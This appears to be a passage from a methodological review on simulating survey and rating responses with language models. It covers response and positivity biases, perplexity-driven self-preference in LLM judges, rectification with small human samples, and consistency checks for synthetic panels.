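People's habits can explain a model's answers only if the model shares them. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do, using 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In some pairs, the second version contained a change that sways people, such as a leading phrase or a reversed list of options. In others, it contained typing errors, which should make no difference. None of the nine models matched people on all five biases in the test, and all reacted to typing errors.

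Three of the models were base versions of Llama 2, and three were the corresponding chat versions, which had also had preference training. The chat versions reacted less to the changes that sway people, especially changes of wording, and more to typing errors. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions reacted significantly to the errors, the chat version reacted more. The largest base model was the most like people overall.

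Pew Research Center respondents had answered the original questions but not the altered versions, so Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected direction of each bias from earlier research and could not check whether the models' biases were the right size. But the result makes it unlikely that these chat models were simply copying human habits, and it suggests that preference training can produce errors in the negative direction. If people tend to agree with a statement and the model does not, synthetic support will be too low, much as in the yes-or-no experiments by Lu and colleagues.

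### When a model writes the persona

Researchers sometimes have a model invent the people as well as their answers. In *A Tale of Two Identities* by Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), 126 Americans described themselves, their values and an average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as people with similar characteristics. The models' descriptions of Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 on an automated measure of sentiment, compared with 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote.

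The models also filled their descriptions of minority groups with words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "vibrant", while people of all groups wrote about work, family and things they liked. The overly positive descriptions were therefore also stereotyped, and the researchers warn that the pleasant tone can hide this.

Cheerful personas might give higher ratings, but the study did not ask them to rate anything. Maier's group took its personas from real participants' records, so this problem can't have affected the consumer surveys. To test whether model-written descriptions raise ratings, a researcher could give a model two descriptions of each person, one written by that person and one by a model, and have it rate the same items with each.

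### Do models prefer text they can predict?

Another proposal concerns the articulation effect. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Perplexity summarises how badly the text surprises it:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent, conventional prose usually has a low perplexity. If models rate text higher because it is easy to predict, they will overrate such prose.

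*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reported that GPT-4 favoured predictable summaries more than expert raters did, and *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar bias in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used this bias to explain why models favour their own writing. They took 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared answers by two models. Six models judged the same pairs, and the researchers sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Four of the six reacted more strongly to predictability than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of the models judged similarly whether or not they had written one of the answers. GPT-4 had the strongest preference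 for its own answers, but its perplexities were not available.

Predictable text may also be better in ways that the human votes capture poorly, so an experiment is more convincing. In *Perplexity Trap* (2025), a language model rewrote documents with varying amounts of randomness. The less random versions were more predictable, and search systems based on language models gave them higher relevance scores even though the meaning was the same. However, these systems match documents to queries and do not rate quality.

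Tests from 2026 suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation:

- Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges supported answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did. Accounting for predictability reduced the statistical link between family and support by 61%, but some of it remained.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still favoured their own work among the most predictable quarter of answers, clearly for programming and barely for health questions.
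- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference when answers were in different languages. A preference for English remained at equal perplexity.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated one another's selections. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two models that gave almost everything the same rating, the models did not favour their own selections overall. This fits the predictability explanation, since no model's wording was more familiar. But the same selections scored about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when the prompt called them the model's own than when it attributed them to another model.

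### Does post-training create the taste for predictable text?

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base version through instruction tuning and preference training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and compared pairs of stories by the other family. Their stories became more predictable after post-training, with surprise, as measured by an outside model, falling about 24% for Zephyr and 8% for OLMo-2.

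Post-training hardly changed how much the models favoured predictable stories when acting as judges. OLMo-2 already favoured them slightly beforehand, and this preference stayed about the same. Zephyr had no such preference at first and, if anything, shifted towards less predictable stories. The results are still compatible with an increase of up to about five percentage points in the preference for predictable stories, for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Post-training strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories, while its effect on OLMo-2's length preference depended on whether the question asked for the "better" or the "more creative" story.

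So if these models prefer predictable text at all, the preference is more likely to come from pretraining. But people did not rate the stories, so the result does not show whether either version of a model overrated predictable prose. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, several came out incoherent. In a blind reading of eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six, so a model with the same preference could have been right.

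Predictable text may not resemble the pretraining text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written passages. The post-trained models' continuations shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of human text. One detector classified 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as machine-written, compared with 9.2% of the base models'. A preference for machine-written text, such as the one *LLM-REVal* found, is therefore hard to explain by familiar phrases from the pretraining text alone.

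### Which comparisons exist for each effect

The evidence on causes is very uneven. "None" in this table means that no published test seems to exist.

| Effect | Base against post-trained model | With and without persona | Model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Survey answers, not ratings of items (Li and colleagues) | Products (Maier and colleagues) and survey answers (Li and colleagues) | Many kinds of item |
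| Recency | None | None | None for topical subjects |
| Articulation | Stories, without human ratings (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | None | Controlled pairs of answers (Soumik; Bharadwaj and colleagues) |

Any explanation of the recency bias is speculative. The most obvious possible cause is enthusiastic writing from before the training cutoff. Preference training could also contribute if people chose answers that sounded up to date. A persona might weaken the bias, since a retired farmer has less reason than a technology journalist to care about the latest trend, or it might exaggerate the difference between the two.

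A difference in dates between the human answers and the models' training text could also look like a recency effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that their human answers date from 2019, while the training text extends to 2024 or 2025. They do not know whether the models simulate one period or a mixture of several. If enthusiasm for a subject grew between 2019 and 2024, a model that accurately reflected 2024 would seem to overrate it. Comparing base and post-trained versions would not reveal this error, because both learned from the same text. To detect it, the researchers would need human ratings from more than one year.

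## Can a small human sample correct the biases?

A small human sample can remove the bias from an item's average rating if people in that sample have rated the item. Rectification does this by measuring the model's error on a few people and subtracting it from many synthetic ratings. In the tests so far, nearly all of the accuracy came from the human ratings. Correcting items that only the model has rated is harder because the error can differ from item to item.

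### How rectification works

Suppose a museum wants to know how its 10,000 members would rate a planned exhibition from 1 to 5. It simulates every member from its records, and the synthetic ratings average 4.2. It also asks 100 randomly chosen members, whose ratings average 3.5. The synthetic ratings for those same 100 members average 4.1, so the model overestimated their ratings by an average of 0.6 points. Subtracting 0.6 from 4.2 gives an estimate of 3.6 for the whole membership.

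The general formula is

estimate = mean of N synthetic ratings + mean of (human − synthetic rating) over n people.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that it follows the logic of the difference estimator, a classical survey technique.

A constant offset cancels out, because if the model's ratings rose by one point for everybody, the first term would rise by one point and the second would fall by the same amount. The museum doesn't need to know why the ratings are too high. For a single exhibition, positivity bias, bias toward its topical subject and bias toward its well-written description all add to the same gap, and the correction removes their sum.

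Rearranging the formula shows where the estimate comes from:

estimate = human mean + (mean of N synthetic ratings − mean of n synthetic ratings).

For the museum, this is 3.5 + (4.2 − 4.1) = 3.6. The 3.5 is the average of the human answers, and the model contributes only the 0.1, which adjusts for the 100 sampled members being, judging by their records, slightly less keen than the rest. If the model gave every member the same rating, as it would without personas, the bracket would be zero and the museum would be left with the plain human average.

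The 100 people have to be a random sample of the members. If only enthusiasts reply, the human mean is too high and so is the corrected estimate.

### How much precision the model adds

Let y be one person's rating and x the rating by that person's synthetic counterpart. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(x)/N + Var(y − x)/n,

compared with Var(y)/n for the plain human average. Synthetic ratings are cheap, so N can be very large and the first term almost disappears. Rectification then improves precision only if the errors y − x vary less than the human ratings themselves.

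This condition is demanding because, when human and synthetic ratings have equal standard deviations, their correlation across people must exceed 0.5 for the model to help at all. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.35. Then Var(y − x) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 1.3, which is larger than the human variance of 1. The museum's 100 people would give an estimate only as precise as one from 77 people without the model.

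A tuned version avoids this loss by multiplying all the synthetic ratings by a weight λ between 0 and 1. When N is large, the best weight is the slope from a regression of y on x, and the effective sample size becomes

n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between x and y. With a correlation of 0.35, the best weight in the example is 0.35 and the 100 people are worth 1/(1 − 0.35²) times as many, or 114. Doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of about 0.71.

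The correlation in this formula is across individuals who rate the same item, whereas most studies report the correlation across the mean ratings of different items. A model could rank twenty products perfectly but be unable to predict which shoppers like a given product more. In that case, the model would not improve the rectified estimate of each product's average.

### What happened in real surveys

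*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested rectification on three questions from American surveys. One asked people to list everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, which the researchers converted into calories. The others asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of their decisions. The researchers generated synthetic answers with GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models, in up to four ways, and used 100 human answers for the correction. The errors below are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions. The gains in effective sample size are listed in the order food, living standards, court.

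| Basis of the synthetic answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, tuned correction | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | 6.1%, 4.8%, 2.6% |
| Demographics and the person's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 14.2%, 5.6%, 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey's earlier waves | 34.7% | 2.8% | 2.8%, 1.3%, 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3%, 1.7%, 1.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 24% to 86% for the uncorrected errors, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. Without tuning, the correction still reduced the errors to between 7% and 19%, but it lowered the effective sample size by about a third or more on average, as we would expect from the example with a correlation of 0.35.

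The human sample accounts for almost all of the fall in error from around 50% to around 5%. The researchers measured error as the distance from the true average, so the figures include ordinary sampling error. A 14% larger effective sample reduces sampling error by only about 6%. If the corrected estimate is typically off by 4.0%, the plain average of the same 100 people, without the model, would be off by about 4.3%.

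A gain of 14% implies a correlation of about 0.35 between synthetic and human calorie counts. Even this gain required prompts that described each person's eating habits as well as their demographics. Another model had inferred those habits from an earlier day's record. With demographics alone, the gain was 6%.

In a further test, Krsteski and colleagues asked how much money people would want to join a vaccine trial with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal infection. No method gained more than 1.8%. The baseline, which used people's own answers from an earlier wave, gained 584%.

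The gains are also small across larger collections of questions. Wei and Zhu applied rectification to 83 outcomes from two big American surveys, one mainly about opinions and one about health, and took the personal characteristics for the large synthetic sample from a census survey. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7% to 12%. Language models raised it by less.

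Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in a survey on economic behaviour, simulated with GPT-4o, and for 40 of 133 in an election survey, simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tuned rectification reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second.

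### Where to spend the human answers

A researcher with a limited number of human answers can also use some of them to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to imitate them. Those answers cannot then be used for the correction, because the fine-tuned model fits them unusually well and its error on them would look too small.

Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of splitting 1,000 answers from the food survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. It averaged 1.2% when 200 answers or fewer were used for fine-tuning, 1.9% with 400, and 3.0% with 600 or more. They recommend reserving most human answers for correction.

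When Krsteski's group used up to 200 of the 1,000 human answers for fine-tuning, the gain in effective sample size was only about 0.3%. If that gain is relative to the answers left for correction, as its size suggests, then with 200 used for fine-tuning, the other 800 gave about as much precision as 802 would have without the model. A plain average of all 1,000 would probably have been more precise. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the researcher wants to ask the model follow-up questions later, and for that purpose the group advises using all the answers for training.

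In a survey with many questions, the researcher also has to decide how many people should answer each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after making the best use of the model's answers. If all questions are equally important and equally expensive, the number of people per question should be proportional to √A.

Suppose two questions have difficulties of 1 and 4, and the budget covers 300 answers. An even split gives a total variance of 1/150 + 4/150 = 0.033. The square-root rule assigns 100 people to the easier question and 200 to the harder one, which lowers the total variance by 10%, to 1/100 + 4/200 = 0.030.

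A question's difficulty is unknown until people answer it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted it from the question's wording with a model trained on earlier questions. Combining these predictions with tuned rectification reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in the economic survey and 10.5% in the election survey. A wrong prediction wastes some answers but does not bias the final estimates.

Most of the improvement thus came from distributing people better across the questions. Part of it might be achievable without a language model. Where the best weight is zero, A is the variance of the human answers, and statisticians have long assigned more people to questions whose answers vary more.

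According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number of human answers needed to make a synthetic panel safe depends on the response rate, how much the answers vary and which subgroup is of interest, among other things.

### Correcting items that nobody has rated

A single correction shifts every rating by the same amount, so it can make some groups' results less accurate when the error differs between groups. In the food survey, a fine-tuned model's error was 13.9% for men and 4.6% for women. After Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction, the error fell to 8.7% for men but rose to 7.3% for women.

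The same difficulty arises with items. In the earlier example with five essays, the model overrated the first four by an average of 0.75 points, and it overrated the recent or polished ones by more. Suppose an editor subtracts 0.75 from every synthetic rating.

| Essay | Human mean | Synthetic mean | Minus 0.75 | Minus predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, polished | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.4 |
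| Old, plain, strong | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.25 | 3.6 |

The recent, polished essay still comes out ahead, although people prefer the other one. Subtracting a constant can never change a ranking.

The last column uses the regression instead. It starts from a gap of 0.75, then adds 0.15 if the essay is recent and 0.2 if it is polished, or subtracts the same amounts if it is old or plain. The predicted gap is therefore 1.1 for the recent, polished essay and 0.4 for the old, plain one. Subtracting these gaps from the simulated means gives the human mean for both essays.

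The editor can estimate these terms only if people have rated essays of every kind, old and recent, plain and polished. If people rated only recent, polished essays, the editor would measure a gap of 1.1 and apply it to every essay, which would lower the strong plain essay's score to 2.9. The rated set also has to include strong plain essays and weak polished ones.

Spreading the ratings over many essays makes the estimated biases more precise. Suppose the editor can afford 600 human ratings, individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and the gaps vary by 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to polish or recency. With 30 ratings for each of 20 essays, half of them polished, the difference in gap between polished and plain essays has a standard error of 0.16. With 10 ratings for each of 60 essays, it is 0.11. However, each essay's human mean is noisier in the larger set, so a regression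 that includes these means needs the split-panel correction described earlier.

Unlike rectification of a single item, this method assumes that new essays follow the same pattern as the rated ones. The editor can check this by leaving some rated essays out of the regression and seeing how well it predicts their gaps.

### Learning the correction from past surveys

In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) train a program to predict the average human answer to a survey question, leaving the language model unchanged. For each question, the program receives a numerical representation of the wording and 50 answers that GPT-4o gave in the roles of different respondents. It learns how these inputs relate to the human average from questions where that average is known, rather than from features specified in advance, such as polish. It then predicts the human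 average for other questions.

The table shows the average error on questions left out of the training, in points on the original answer scales.

| Survey | GPT-4o's average, uncorrected | Wording only | Wording and mean of 50 answers | Wording and all 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic behaviour | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Public opinion | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

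Using all 50 answers worked better than using their mean, probably because their spread is informative too. Two questions can both have a synthetic average of 3, one because every answer is a 3 and the other because half are 1 and half are 5. The human averages for these two questions may differ from 3 in different ways.

The column for wording alone shows how accurate the program is without GPT-4o's answers. In the public-opinion survey, it was already more accurate than GPT-4o's uncorrected average, and adding GPT-4o's 50 answers reduced the error by another third. For predicting individuals' answers, the equivalent improvement was only 4% to 7% across the three data sets, even with answers from eight models.

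This method does not work from a small human sample. Jiang and Liu trained it on 80% of the questions in each data set, or between 84 and about 330 questions with human answers, so it suits a company with an archive of similar surveys. They did not test it on essays or product ideas that differ in topicality or polish. A representation of wording mainly captures the subject, so the program might learn to correct a bias toward fashionable topics more easily than one toward smooth prose.

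### Comparing two versions

Some researchers only want to know which of two messages works better. A constant bias then cancels out, as it did for two versions of one item. Subtracting one synthetic mean from the other in the regression introduced earlier gives

s₁ − s₂ = (1 + c)(h₁ − h₂) + r(R₁ − R₂) + p(P₁ − P₂) + error.

The positivity term, a, has disappeared. The recency and articulation terms disappear only if the two messages are equally recent and equally polished.

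The most extensive test of such comparisons is a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

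Bickley, an economics researcher who describes the published study, reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This means c is about 1 in the equation. Halving the predicted differences would make their size more realistic without changing their order. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

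Halving the simulated differences does not remove an articulation effect. Suppose a health service compares two vaccination letters that make the same argument, one written by an advertising agency and one by a busy nurse. Real patients rate the agency's letter 3.6 and the nurse's 3.5, while simulated patients rate them 4.6 and 3.9. Half of the simulated 0.7-point difference is 0.35, still more than three times the real difference. If the nurse's letter had the better argument, simulated patients could easily still rate the agency's letter higher.

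The high correlation in the experiments does not rule out such errors. Researchers usually write all the messages in an experiment themselves, so the messages may differ little in polish. A health service could likewise have one editor put both letters into the same style before the simulation, provided that patients receive the edited versions.

The other remedy is to have some patients rate each letter and correct the two letters' averages separately, which removes recency and articulation effects as well as positivity. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) examines when several estimators of this kind improve precision in experiments. The paper also provides software for choosing an estimator and dividing the budget between people and predictions.

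### Do synthetic answers beat cheap predictors?

Rectification works with any prediction, including one from a simple table of how people of a given age and education usually answer. A language model is worth using only if it predicts answers more accurately than such a table.

A small human sample often does not correct the biases at the level of individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues compared four language models with conventional predictors fitted to half of the human records. One predictor was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On American attitude questions, the table matched 58.9% of people's answers, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, matched 62.2%. The best language model only equalled the table. On questions about values from 63 countries, the table matched 38.8% of answers and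 the best language model 27.7%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers much better, especially when they gave a probability for each option. But they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups by a factor of two to four. A company looking for the group with the strongest opinion would have chosen the wrong one in half the American cases and most of the international ones.

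In the survey data that Krsteski's group used, party affiliation was the background fact most strongly correlated with opinions of the Supreme Court justices, at 0.51. The formula for tuned rectification, adjusted for the survey's modest size, implies that party alone could have raised the effective sample size by about a quarter. The language models' prompts included the person's party, yet the largest gain on this question was 6.5%, from GPT-4o mini.

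Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested a different kind of predictor that needs little computation, for filling gaps in partly completed questionnaires. It turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the answer whose sentence embedding is most similar to that of an answer the person has already given. Three language models outperformed it in a survey on automated cars, but had no clear advantage in a survey on light electric vehicles when only 20% of the answers were known. Only the data on automated cars are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

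Chen's lookup table required thousands of human answers to the same question, which do not exist for a new product. Demographics also cannot explain why the same people prefer one shampoo to another. Language models are more useful in these cases. In the consumer surveys by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked products better than a conventional model that used demographics and broad product facts.

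Synthetic answers therefore seem to carry more information about items than about individuals. This limits how much rectification can improve the estimate of a single item's average, because the gain in precision comes only from predicting individuals' answers. Synthetic answers are more useful for comparing items, but recency and articulation effects also distort those comparisons most.

### Checks that need few human answers

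Researchers can detect some faults before they pay for a human survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and applies them to nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini. The models rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person.

The first check is for logical consistency. If simulated men give a claim an average of 2 out of 6 and simulated women give it 4, the average for people overall must be between 2 and 4. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic, such as abortion. The overall average fell between the two groups' averages for at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations. A stricter version requires one fixed mix of men and women to explain the averages for all claims on a topic, and 19 of the 96 combinations passed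 it.

A failure can be too small to affect a decision. For example, the model fails on that claim if simulated men average 4.00, women 4.02 and the average person 4.05.

The other check compares the simulation with what informed people would expect. Men and women should agree about trivial claims such as "A circle is round" and differ about some claims on abortion. No model met both expectations. GPT-4 and Mistral Large showed no significant gender difference on either kind of claim. One version of GPT-3.5 showed a difference on both, with women 3.4 points above men on abortion on a six-point scale. Fine-tuning and worked examples generally brought the models closer to expectations but did little to improve their logical consistency.

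A model could pass both checks and still have a positivity bias. If it rated everything one point too high, the average person's rating would still fall between those of men and women, and the difference between men's and women's ratings would stay the same. Detecting this error requires at least a few human ratings.
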